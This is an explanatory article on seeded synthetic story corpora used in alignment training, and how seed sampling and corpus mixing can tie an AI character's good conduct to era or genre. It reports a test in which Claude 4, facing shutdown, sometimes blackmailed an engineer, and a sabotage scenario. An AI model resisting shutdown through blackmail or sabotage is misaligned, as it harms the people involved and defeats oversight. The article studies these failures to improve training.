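# Spurious correlations between story context and AI good behaviour in seeded training corpora

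## How seeded stories about AI are made and why models are trained on them

A seeded corpus is a collection of stories that a language model writes from *seeds*. Each story has its own seed, a small set of values (an era, a literary form, a tone, a narrator, a principle) that a program inserts into the prompt. Developers and researchers now train other language models on seeded stories in which AI characters act with integrity by owning up to mistakes, refusing to deceive people and accepting correction. They hope that a model trained on enough of these stories will behave the same way when it works as an assistant, or as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools.

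Suppose a developer trains a model on twenty thousand such stories, most of them gentle historical tales. In one, an automaton keeps honest accounts for a miller. In another, a clockwork librarian admits to misfiling a deed. The developer then deploys the model as an agent in a company's software, a very different setting, where it handles tickets and approves payments. The model may have learned that AIs are honest, or only that AIs are honest in gentle historical tales. The stories fit both lessons equally well, so the model may not be honest in its new setting.

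No published experiment appears to have varied the link between setting and conduct in a corpus of AI stories. Any answer to whether a model could learn from such a corpus to behave well only in certain settings must therefore rely on related experiments and on reasoning about how these corpora are made.

### Where stories enter training

Language models go through several stages of training, and the stories usually come in before the model has become an assistant at all.

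In *pretraining*, by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. This produces a *base model*, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a ghost story but has no settled character of its own. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards.

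The next phase is *midtraining*, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes more specialised data into general text, and that is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use the phase to improve data quality, adjust the learning schedule and lengthen the texts that the model can handle. Tice's group trained on another 50 billion tokens in this phase.

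Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In *chat fine-tuning*, the model learns from transcripts of conversations between a user and an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers or actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Models are mostly trained on these stories through *synthetic document fine-tuning*. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) use this term for training a base model on documents written by other language models, before chat fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, call much the same method alignment midtraining. Their documents look like pretraining text, with no user and assistant turns, and are mixed one to one with ordinary pretraining data. Tice's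 group added synthetic documents earlier in training, during both pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the tokens. Some of these were science fiction passages and film plot summaries. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning on stories of 500 to 1,000 words about human characters, to see what carries over to the assistant.

The format matters more than the names. A chat transcript shows the model what the assistant should say, while a story shows what a character did and leaves open whether the assistant is that sort of character. The training therefore works as the developer hopes only if the model generalises from the character to the assistant.

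### Why anyone writes them

The motive for training models on seeded stories is a worry about what has already been written about AI. Web text contains a great deal about AI, and much of it is grim, including descriptions of murderous computers in films and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that a powerful model that learns to predict such text becomes more likely to adopt the bad goals it describes. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

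In the proposed mechanism, the base model learns what characters labelled "AI" tend to do, and post-training then has it play a character with that label. The post-training examples determine how the character behaves in situations they cover well, and in other situations the model falls back on its earlier expectation. Tice's group call this expectation the *alignment prior*, meaning the distribution over good and bad behaviours from which a base model draws when a prompt makes it act as a particular persona.

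Kutasov and colleagues think that something like this happened to Claude 4, a family of Anthropic's models. In a test scenario where the model worked as an agent and faced shutdown, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Its safety training had consisted almost wholly of chat, without tools. Their hypothesis is that the model continued the prompt as though it were the opening of a dramatic story, and so fell back on what pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in such a story. One observation fits: in a related sabotage scenario the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had some name other than Claude. (It still misbehaved a good deal under its own name, so the name was not the whole of it.)

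Not everyone found the worry convincing. In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader expected that a sufficiently capable system would rediscover deception even if its training text were clean. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, replied that the claim was about what a model is inclined to do, not what it knows about. Another reader doubted that fiction was the cause, because a model can learn the idea of self-preservation from text with no fictional AI in it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought pretraining had only a minority influence on a model's alignment and that both phases of post-training mattered much more. Turner also called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

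In controlled experiments by Tice's group, base models choosing between one aligned and one misaligned action picked the misaligned one 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs to the training data raised that rate to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

That asymmetry suits the remedy the story writers already had in mind, which is to add stories about AIs of better character rather than remove every story about a sinister robot from the pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues give a further reason for choosing fiction, which is that a narrator can report what a character considered and why it acted as it did. Enthusiasts outside the large companies had the same idea. Aaron, in *Silicon Morality Plays*, released five thousand machine-written novels that retell public-domain plots with a helpful AI companion added, and announced a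 further corpus about an invented benevolent being, later named XXF. But Baines and colleagues, who ran some of the larger open experiments, judge the public evidence for alignment midtraining to be limited.

### One story, from seed to corpus

If a developer simply asks a language model for twenty thousand stories about an honest AI, the model will write much the same story each time. Developers usually address this by seeding. The example below is invented and much smaller than a real pipeline.

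The developer first lists the *attributes*, which are the ways stories should differ, and the possible values for each. A program then picks one value for each attribute.

| Attribute | List of values | Value drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Era | Middle Ages, 1920s, present day, far future | 1920s |
| Form | letters, diary, court record, plain narrative | letters |
| Tone | gentle, tense, comic, bleak | gentle |
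| Narrator | the AI, a child, a colleague, an outsider | a colleague |
| Principle | admit mistakes, do not deceive, accept correction, protect secrets | admit mistakes |

The five drawn values are the seed. The program inserts them into a template to make a prompt such as "Write a story set in the 1920s, told through letters by a colleague of the AI, gentle in tone, in which the AI admits a mistake." A language model, called the *writer model*, then writes the story. It might produce letters from a shipping clerk to her sister about a calculating machine in the back office that reports an error in its own cargo tally before anyone has noticed.

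The stories are then filtered. A program can remove near-duplicates, and a language model can check that the AI in each story followed the principle. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, score their documents for consistency with the text describing Claude's values and keep only those that score well. The program then draws another seed. Five lists of four values allow 4⁵ = 1,024 different seeds, so a corpus of 20,000 stories would use each seed about twenty times if the program drew all values evenly and the filter removed nothing.

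Only the machine's confession and its reasons for confessing show the conduct that the developer wants to teach. The rest of the finished story, including the decade, the letters, the gentleness and the clerk, is *context*. The seed specified only part of that context, and the writer model added the rest, including the shipping office and the affectionate sister.

### From three random words to story parameters

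The technique is older than the interest in well-behaved AI characters. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) wanted to find out how small a language model could be and still write coherent English, so they needed a large body of very simple text. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for stories that a three-year-old could follow, but the stories came out much alike even at high temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random.

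TinyStories used a list of about 1,500 basic words and drew one verb, one noun and one adjective from it for each story. If the list splits evenly into 500 words of each type, there are 125 million possible combinations. Each prompt also included a random subset of story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. One prompt combined "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" with dialogue and a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until the roof falls in during a thunderstorm.

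Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found the TinyStories texts still too uniform, with "once upon a time" occurring in 59% of them. They also wanted labels, because the published dataset did not record what sort of story each text was. Their own dataset, of about two million stories each in English and Japanese, replaces the random words with higher-level parameters. Every prompt names a topic (pirates, school life, robots and technology), a theme (honesty, betrayal, scheming), a writing style (noir, whimsical) and a narrative feature (a flashback, an unreliable narrator). Half the prompts add a point of grammar, a third add an author persona, and the prompt also constrains the story's first word, down to its initial letter. These parameters are already close to the seeds of today's AI stories. Because the program chooses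 their values for each prompt, the values also serve as labels for the stories.

Finke and colleagues checked whether the stories matched the labels requested for them. They gave 200 stories to a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, along with the full list of possible values for each label, and asked it to recover the labels from the text. The list lengths below are counts of the values they published, and the column for blind guessing is calculated from those counts.

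| Label | Values on the list | Accuracy of a blind guess | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 48 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Theme | 63 | 0.02 | 0.225 |
| Style | 23 | 0.04 | 0.145 |
| Narrative feature | 26 | 0.04 | 0.155 |

The judge beat chance on every label but missed the requested style in about six out of seven stories. Some of these misses may be small errors, because some label values are close in meaning (whimsical, playful and lighthearted are all on the list). The writer model may also not have followed the request; the template only asks that a story "ideally" include the narrative feature. Or the judge may have been poor at the task. Finke and colleagues did not try further to improve its answers, and they treat the figures as lower bounds on the quality of the labels.

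A second test supports them on this. They trained small language models on the stories and then fitted *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the same labels. For all but the smallest model, the probes did markedly better than the judge. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from roughly 250,000 labelled stories and the judge had no examples. But it suggests that the texts contain more information about their seeds than the judge could extract, and that models of only a few million parameters, trained only to predict the next token, learn to represent theme and style internally. A model trained on stories about AI will presumably represent their tone and genre too, whether or not anyone intended it to.

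Both projects introduced seeding to make their stories more diverse, and they measured success by diversity. Finke and colleagues counted repeated phrases, tested how well the stories compress and had a model grade the variety of style and content. Independence between attributes is a different aim. Suppose half of a thousand stories are set in the 1920s and half in the present day, and half are gentle and half tense. If era and tone are independent, each of the four combinations has about 250 stories. If all the 1920s stories are gentle and all the present-day ones tense, the totals for each era and tone stay the same, and a count of repeated phrases might hardly change, but a story's tone can now be predicted from its era. A program that draws each value separately produces independent seeds, more or less as a by-product. The stories written from those seeds may not keep that independence,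 and the SimpleStories test cannot show whether they do, because the judge's scores cover each label by itself and not which labels occur together in the finished text.

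## What makes a link between story context and good behaviour spurious

When era, tone or some other piece of context predicts how the AI in a story behaves, a model can learn good behaviour as a feature of that context. A link between era and tone does little harm by itself. Whether a link between context and behaviour is spurious depends on the rule the developer meant to teach.

Write B for the AI's behaviour, with B = 1 for good conduct and B = 0 for bad, and write C for the context. P(B = 1 | C = c) is then the probability of good conduct in context c. The intended rule is that the trained model behaves equally well everywhere:

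P(B = 1 | C = c) = P(B = 1) for every context c

In the training mixture, the same expression stands for a share of texts, which can differ between contexts. If AIs behave well in 40% of the science fiction and 80% of everything else, B depends on C. This dependence exists in the texts, but the correlation is spurious because the intended rule does not include it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding no single feature should carry information about the right answer, so every correlation between one feature and a label is spurious. For example, the word "amazing" usually indicates a favourable film review, but it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader judges by the whole text. Formally, they require the labels to be equally likely given any one feature. This would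 be undesirable for stories about integrity, because half of them would have to show AIs behaving badly. But Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that independence can replace equal likelihood without affecting their claims. The intended rule requires only independence, so AIs may behave well in 95% of texts as long as the share is 95% in each context.

Eisenstein also uses invented restaurant reviews to show that a word's correlation with a verdict doesn't tell us whether the word affects it. Suppose reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. The dish then predicts the verdict, but swapping one dish for the other in a sentence wouldn't change it. Now suppose that "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Neither the verb nor the adjective after it predicts the verdict by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. Word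 counts therefore aren't enough to identify spurious correlations, and Eisenstein concludes that doing so requires knowledge of the subject. For AI stories, this means judging how the AI ought to behave. If moving the miller's automaton to a modern office wouldn't change what it ought to do, a correlation between setting and conduct is spurious.

### Correlation, missing coverage and narrow diversity

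Three different faults in a training corpus can make a model behave well only in some settings, and people often confuse them. Each invented corpus below has 9,000 stories and one of these faults.

| Fault | Historical stories | Office stories | Space stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 3,000, all with good AIs | 3,000, half with good AIs | 3,000, none with good AIs |
| Missing coverage | 4,500, all with good AIs | 4,500, all with good AIs | none |
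| Narrow diversity | 8,800, all with good AIs | 100, all with good AIs | 100, all with good AIs |

In the correlated corpus, a story's setting predicts how its AI behaves. The setting doesn't predict behaviour in the corpus with missing coverage, because every AI there is good, but a model trained on that corpus has to extrapolate to spaceship settings. The narrow corpus covers all three settings, but almost everything a model learns from it about AIs in general comes from historical stories.

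Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, drew the same distinctions for image classifiers, under the names spurious correlation, unseen data shift and low-data drift. They start from an identity, which in the letters used here reads:

P(B) = Σ P(B | C = c) · P(C = c), summed over all contexts c

A correlation is a property of P(B | C), the probability of the behaviour given the context, while missing coverage and narrow diversity are properties of P(C), how often each context occurs. Where coverage is missing, P(C = c) is zero and P(B | C = c) is undefined in the corpus. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example of complete dependence, in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so a classifier can identify each shape from its colour alone.

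The distinction matters because a fix for one fault may not fix another. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates correlation shift from diversity shift. A feature adds to diversity shift if it occurs in training or in testing but not in both. It adds to correlation shift if it occurs in both but its association with the labels differs between them. Features that are rare in either get little weight in the measure of correlation shift. The paper compared ordinary training with fifteen algorithms meant to improve generalisation, on four image datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. Most of the algorithms beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups. The experiments used image classifiers, but a developer of story corpora has the same reason to find out which fault is present before trying to fix it.

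### When every AI in the corpus is good

In a corpus written to teach integrity, the AIs normally behave well in every story, so B = 1 throughout and P(B = 1 | C = c) is 1 for every context that occurs. Genre cannot correlate with conduct because there is no bad conduct, which can make the problem seem absent.

It has not, because the model also learns from everything else in the training mixture. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar situation in chat models. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, so a behaviour can become correlated with other features that distinguish its dataset. In the data for Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all its training data, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model learned to answer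 elaborately worded requests with code, even when the problem was about language.

Another of Tülu 3's datasets has some 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these contain false claims about inventions, such as a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct reply denies the claim. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues found that the data had caused this error, because it became rarer when they trained models with fewer of the false claims or added true claims with correct answers. They observe that post-training data usually demonstrates a behaviour without fully specifying when it applies. Their examples are chat replies, not stories, so they bear on AI characters only by analogy. But they show that a model can learn to tie a behaviour to the wrong features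 even when every example in a dataset demonstrates that behaviour.

Even if a seeded corpus contains only good AIs, such a link can arise when the corpus is combined with the rest of the training mixture. In an invented example, the mixture already contains 100,000 texts about AI. Of these, 80,000 are science fiction, in which 40% of the AIs are good, and 20,000 are other texts, in which 80% are good. A developer adds 40,000 seeded stories, all with good AIs and none of them science fiction. The last column shows the result if all 40,000 had been science fiction instead.

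| Texts with good AIs | Before | 40,000 stories added outside science fiction | 40,000 stories added inside science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 32,000 of 80,000 (40%) | 32,000 of 80,000 (40%) | 72,000 of 120,000 (60%) |
| Other texts | 16,000 of 20,000 (80%) | 56,000 of 60,000 (93%) | 16,000 of 20,000 (80%) |
| All texts | 48,000 of 100,000 (48%) | 88,000 of 140,000 (63%) | 88,000 of 140,000 (63%) |

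Every added story has a good AI in it, and the overall share of good AIs rises from 48% to 63%. But the share stays at 40% in science fiction while it rises to 93% in the other stories, so the gap grows from 40 percentage points to 53. Genre now predicts conduct better than it did before, which a developer who tracked only the overall share would miss.

Closing the gap with more stories would take a lot of writing. A share of 80% means four good texts for every bad one, so the 48,000 science fiction texts with bad AIs would require 192,000 with good AIs. Only 32,000 exist, so the developer would have to add another 160,000, four times the size of the corpus it has already added. Matching the 93% that the other texts have now reached would take 640,000 good texts in total.

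These are shares of texts, and a model's behaviour need not change in proportion to them. A small number of examples can have a large effect. Among the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's data, only 220 taught the model who had made it, and Murray and colleagues found that these were enough to make it sometimes name the same maker for other companies' models. Changing what a model expects of science fiction could take well under 160,000 stories, but the number can't be calculated from these shares alone.

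A link can also form between the context and the kind of good behaviour shown. Suppose that the AIs in all the space stories accept being shut down, while those in the historical stories admit mistakes. B is still constant, but only because it combines the two principles. The rate at which AIs accept shutdown when someone tries to switch them off is 100% in the space stories and undefined in the historical ones, where nobody tries. The historical stories don't teach an AI to resist, but they leave a gap that the model may fill from the space stories or from much older texts about computers that fight back. The corpus lacks stories for some pairs of principle and setting, which is easy to overlook because each principle and each setting has plenty of stories when counted separately.

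Some contexts occur in no story at all. If the list of settings has no present-day software company, a model that works in one can rely only on the older texts and its own generalisation, which may be good. Wiles and colleagues count something as unseen data shift only if training includes at least two values of the attribute, because an attribute must vary in training before a model can learn to ignore it. By the same reasoning, a model trained on stories in forty settings has a better chance of behaving well in a new setting than a model trained on stories in only one.

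### From a correlation to bad conduct

A correlation in the training mixture does not by itself make a model misbehave. The worry that it will do so rests on four premises:

1. Models use whatever features of a text help them predict what comes next.
2. In the training mixture, context predicts how an AI behaves.
3. Context is often easier to learn than the reasons behind the behaviour.
4. The deployed model works in contexts that differ from those of the good stories.

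If all four hold, one would expect good behaviour to weaken outside the kind of setting in which the model read about good AIs, though some of the four are better supported than others.

The claim that models use predictive features has the most support. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails on data that differs systematically from it. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by position, because the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved. It could not have learned from the training pictures that shape was what mattered. The paper also describes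 a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

Language models can also rely on spurious features, though there is some reason to expect this less of them than of classifiers. A classifier needs only a feature that separates its categories, while the AI's reasons as well as the genre can help a model predict every next word of a story. Geirhos and colleagues draw a similar contrast between classification and generative modelling, but add that pretraining did not solve the problem in early language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Murray and colleagues later found that adding LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, to maths problems without changing the problems themselves made Tülu 3 call on a particular software tool 50% more often. The model had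 no access to the tool, invented the outputs and got more answers wrong.

Learning the right feature also doesn't prevent a model from using the wrong one. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) reports that models trained on skin cancer images learned the robust features whether the bias in their training data was strong or weak, but still used the spurious ones when the test images contained them. Similarly, a model could understand well why an AI should be honest and still base its behaviour on the genre when a prompt supplies one.

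The percentages above are invented, and one would have to count stories to find out whether context predicts conduct in a given mixture. There are good reasons to expect that it does. Gardner and colleagues model biased data as the result of people discarding some examples. Suppose that thriller writers begin with good and bad AIs equally often but discard a draft with a good AI with probability r, because it makes a dull thriller. The share of bad AIs in the finished thrillers is then 1/(2 − r), which is a half when r is zero and two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more thrillers from the same writers does not change that expected share, so a larger web crawl will not remove the link.

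The premise about ease of learning is the weakest of the four. Its main support is work on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it. When a dataset had one simple feature and 249 complicated ones, the networks relied only on the simple one. Scrambling it reduced the networks' ability to rank the examples to chance, while scrambling all 249 others had no effect on that ability. In another dataset, the networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time rather than complicated ones that were always right.

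That result comes from small networks trained on synthetic data and somewhat larger ones trained on composite pictures, with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Shah and colleagues conjecture that it extends to other data, and they also hypothesise that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The difficulty is worse for stories, since it is unclear how to count the straight pieces in a feature such as "noir" or "honest".

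Still, context is plausibly easy to learn. Genre shows in the vocabulary of nearly every sentence, while the AI's reasons may take up one paragraph. To explain why some fine-tuned models misbehave only under certain cues, *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) similarly assumes that the situation a user describes in a chat prompt is a simpler feature than what the user requests.

But "AIs behave well" is a simpler rule than "AIs behave well in gentle historical tales", and it fits a corpus of good AIs just as closely. So simplicity bias should favour the general rule on the seeded stories alone. It should favour context only when the mixture also contains texts in which AIs behave badly, because the model has to predict those too. No published experiment appears to have measured which effect is stronger for stories about AI.

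The last premise, that deployment differs in context, seems obvious, but it is less clear which training texts the prompts in deployment resemble. Much office work looks like technical documentation and has no clear genre. A prompt in which the AI learns that an engineer plans to replace it looks more like the start of a thriller, and Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail by Claude 4 this way. In the study of skin cancer images, unfamiliar patterns in the test data could reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. If language models behave similarly, a prompt unlike any story is less dangerous than one that closely resembles a story in which an AI behaves badly.

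### Genre as real information

An obvious objection to calling any of this spurious is that sinister computers are common in science fiction. A model that predicts one there has learned something true about literature, and would be worse at predicting text if it had not.

The objection is right about prediction. Gardner and colleagues concede the same about "amazing": a system that only has to classify film reviews does well to use the word, but the correlation is misleading when the goal is to understand how language expresses an opinion. With AI stories, the goal changes when the model stops predicting a character and starts acting as an assistant. Eisenstein says the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to who the actors are, though not independent of it. Popular actors may get more good reviews, but swapping the name in a given review should not change how it is read. Likewise,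 the conduct of fictional AIs can depend on genre, provided that the assistant's own conduct stays the same when the genre of the prompt changes.

A developer therefore does not need to make the model ignorant of genre. The danger is that the model will apply what it believes about AI characters to its own conduct as an assistant. The alignment prior hypothesis proposes that a model's idea of how it should act draws on its idea of what AIs in stories do. If so, a model that correctly believes AIs in thrillers tend to behave badly can behave badly itself when a prompt reads like a thriller.

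Some features of a context should change what the model does, and a rule of strict independence would wrongly rule out their influence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two measures to distinguish features a model should use from those it should ignore. A feature has a high *probability of necessity* if changing it would be likely to change the right answer, and a high *probability of sufficiency* if adding it to an example would be likely to produce that answer. When the task is to judge a film review, the director's name is low on both measures, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

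In the story about the calculating machine and its cargo tally, the decade is like the director's name. The machine has the same duty to report its error whether the shipping office is in the 1920s or the far future. A user's request for a play is more like the word "not". If a user asks for a scene in which a ship's computer lies to its crew about the oxygen supply, the model should write convincing lies for the computer. This deceives nobody, because the user knows that it is a play. Without the request, and with the model in charge of a real oxygen supply, the same sentences would be a serious deception. But the request is not sufficient to excuse everything that follows it. If the user breaks off to ask whether the symptoms described in the scene are medically accurate, the model should answer honestly.

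Outside fiction, too, context can change what a model should do. A model playing poker may bluff, since the other players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. An assistant at a clinic should not tell a caller which patients have appointments that afternoon, while an assistant at a parcel depot can usually tell a customer when the van is due. The same principles apply in all these cases, and the context supplies the facts they apply to, such as who has consented to what and whose secret it is. B should therefore not depend on context that leaves such facts unchanged, and for many pairs of stories, deciding whether the facts have changed takes human judgement.

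Treating necessary and irrelevant features alike can make a model worse. Joshi and colleagues found that language classifiers performed significantly worse when a necessary feature was removed from their internal representations. Balancing the training data also didn't make performance uniform across necessary features, though they expect it to do so for irrelevant ones. A developer who tried to make a model ignore fictional framing altogether would probably get one that refuses to write villains or can't distinguish stage directions from orders.

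## How seed sampling and story writing create the link

A developer can accidentally link story context to AI behaviour through ordinary decisions about how to make the stories. The lists of seed values, the way values are sampled from them, the model that writes the stories and the filters can each concentrate one kind of behaviour in one kind of story.

The XXF corpus, which Aaron announced when he released his machine-written novels, is a good example because its prompt and many of its lists are public.

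### The XXF corpus

*Special Persona Training*, a progress report from Aaron's project Hyperstition, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about helpful beings called XXFs. "XXF" is a meaningless string that anyone using the corpus can replace with a name or symbol. The makers wanted to avoid writing about AIs because so much fiction shows them betraying people. They planned to teach a model about a being that did not appear in existing fiction, then tell the model in its standing instructions that it was an XXF.

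The prompt for each story has slots for three principles, the challenges the XXF faces, the stakes, an era, a form, the XXF's role, a tone and a length. The makers also added random words and an entry from TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling conventions. Under the prompt's rules, the writer model must keep the nature of the XXFs ambiguous and must not mention AI, algorithms, robots, computers or automated systems.

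| Slot | Entries on the list | Examples | Two entries that nearly coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 58 | protect confidential information; do not seek power over others | "helpful, honest, and harmless"; "harmless, helpful, and honest" |
| Era | 304 | Sparta; present-day Reykjavik; Lagos in the 2040s | Ming China; Ming China (Forbidden City) |
| Form | 16 | fable; letter; journal entry | fable; parable |
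| Role | 41 | healer's aide; wise advisor | background presence; quiet presence in the background |

Era, form and role alone give 304 × 16 × 41 = 199,424 combinations, about five for every story in the corpus. Choosing three different principles from 58 adds 30,856 options for each combination, for a total of about 6.2 billion possible seeds before counting challenges, stakes, tone and length. The 40,000 stories can therefore use fewer than one in 150,000 of the possible seeds. A corpus this small relative to its seed space depends heavily on which combinations it happens to contain.

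The ban on computers creates a gap in the corpus before the program draws any seeds. Of the 304 eras, 42 are in the present day and 13 are in the 2030s or 2040s, together 18% of the list. Assuming the program drew every entry with equal probability, as all the calculations on this corpus below do, about 7,200 stories have a present or future setting. These settings are places such as gentrifying Brooklyn and rural Tuscany, but none is a software company, and none of the forms is an email, a support ticket or a system log. The corpus therefore has no examples of good conduct at a computer, where a model trained on it will do all its work.

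This is a gap in coverage that the makers accepted deliberately, to keep the XXFs separate from what the model had already read about machines. The corpus's wide range of eras is a strength because it helps a model learn to ignore the period. But the corpus doesn't help a model learn to ignore whether a computer is present, since no XXF is ever near one, and the other texts in the training mixture contain a great deal about how minds in computers behave.

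### Uneven lists

Drawing equally from the entries on the era list gives more stories to settings that have several entries. The list has 304 entries but only 204 different settings. Eighty settings appear both alone and with details in parentheses, and five more appear only in several parenthesised versions. Kamakura Japan appears once alone, once with "samurai culture" and once with "samurai culture, Zen temples", so it gets about 395 stories, while Heian Japan has a single entry and gets about 132.

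Every XXF is good, so this can link era to conduct only when the stories are combined with the rest of the mixture. Suppose the mixture already has 400 stories about supernatural helpers set in each of the two periods, and half the helpers in each period are good. Adding the XXF stories raises the share of good helpers to 75% for Kamakura Japan but only 62% for Heian Japan. The duplicates do little damage, since deployed models will rarely operate in either setting, and the share of present and future settings stays at 18%. Similar duplication would matter more in a list with three entries for spaceships and one for offices.

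The list of principles is uneven. About fifteen of the 58 entries restate a general wish that XXFs be polite, ethical and harmless, while only one states directly that XXFs prefer that "biological beings" (the list's term for people and other living things) remain in control. If the program drew three different principles for each story, about 60% of the stories contain at least one of the general entries, and about 5%, or some 2,070 stories, contain the one about control. Those 2,070 stories have to cover all the eras, forms and roles. Scarce principles are therefore the most exposed to every other mechanism described below.

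A longer list is not necessarily more representative. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, had a language model write lists of topics and then drew one at random for each short story. Longer lists produced more varied stories. But the most varied of their seven datasets was further from a set of real short stories than the least varied one, with a divergence of 3.02 against 2.45, where zero means that the two distributions match. A model asked for more topics supplies more of the kind it already tends to produce, so a developer who lets it write the era list may get four hundred entries that still don't include an ordinary office setting, such as an accounts department.

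### Values that arrive together

The XXF prompt has separate slots for era and form, but other pipelines draw several attributes at once. For the earlier corpus of five thousand novels, Aaron gave the writer model the skeleton of an existing plot. Chat models supplied about 2,000 of these skeletons by summarising popular public-domain fiction, and the other 3,000 came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. A skeleton brings many attributes with it. *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, for example, has a river setting, a boy narrator, much comedy and a man escaping slavery. An AI companion added to that plot will most naturally show its character by helping the fugitive, and is unlikely to have to decide whether to accept being switched off.

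The novels reused old plots because Aaron found that models were bad at stopping at the right point and lost track of open plot threads, so stories written without an existing plot became shapeless. Three tropes drawn at random for each novel weakened the connection somewhat, because they were chosen independently of the plot. But they could not separate a novel's setting from its central moral problem when both came from the same book.

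*Nested drawing* is a more orderly way of arriving at the same difficulty. The program or model first picks a value for one attribute and then picks the next from a list that belongs to that value alone. Kutasov and colleagues describe a pipeline of this kind, which they call a fan-out, for documents that imitate web text and teach Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. It works in five layers:

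1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Claude splits each type into subtypes, several thousand in all.
3. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype in one context window, where it can see its earlier drafts and avoid repeating them.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.
5. Claude scores the results, and the pipeline drops the low scorers.

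One example subtype, a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, fixes a language, a format and an attitude all at once. The instructions that accompany every layer include a request for "a diversity of tones", with some documents critical of the constitution or neutral about it. A fan-out can satisfy this request and still tie tone to format. If most of the sceptical subtypes fall under podcasts and newspaper columns and most of the warm ones under fiction, the corpus contains plenty of both tones but hardly any sceptical fiction.

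Nesting also lets the model's associations influence the seeds. When a program draws tone and format separately, the model doesn't affect which tone goes with which format. In a fan-out, Claude invents the subtypes after seeing the type, so it will presumably choose ones that seem natural for that type. The advantage is that the combinations make sense, whereas drawing everything separately will eventually produce mismatches such as a Phoenician fable about investment advice.

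Kutasov and colleagues seeded almost nothing when they generated the fictional stories for their first experiments. They gave a base model the constitution, told it that Anthropic had asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI, and said that one of those stories followed. Apart from the constitution, the prompt had slots only for the story's length and title. The title might hint at a setting, but the base model chose the era, tone, narrator and moral problem. The prompt doesn't tie context to conduct, but it doesn't prevent such a tie either. For example, every story could take place on a spaceship. The prompt also gives all the stories one piece of context in common, a superintelligent AI, which few people will mention when they ask an assistant for help with a spreadsheet.

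### Discarded seeds and discarded drafts

Separate draws produce some absurd combinations, which a developer might want to reject before paying a model to write the stories. The XXF lists can produce many of these. Under three of the principles, for example, XXFs are meant to be careful with medical, legal and financial matters, and the legal one has them suggest consulting a lawyer, which doesn't fit a story set in an Olmec village.

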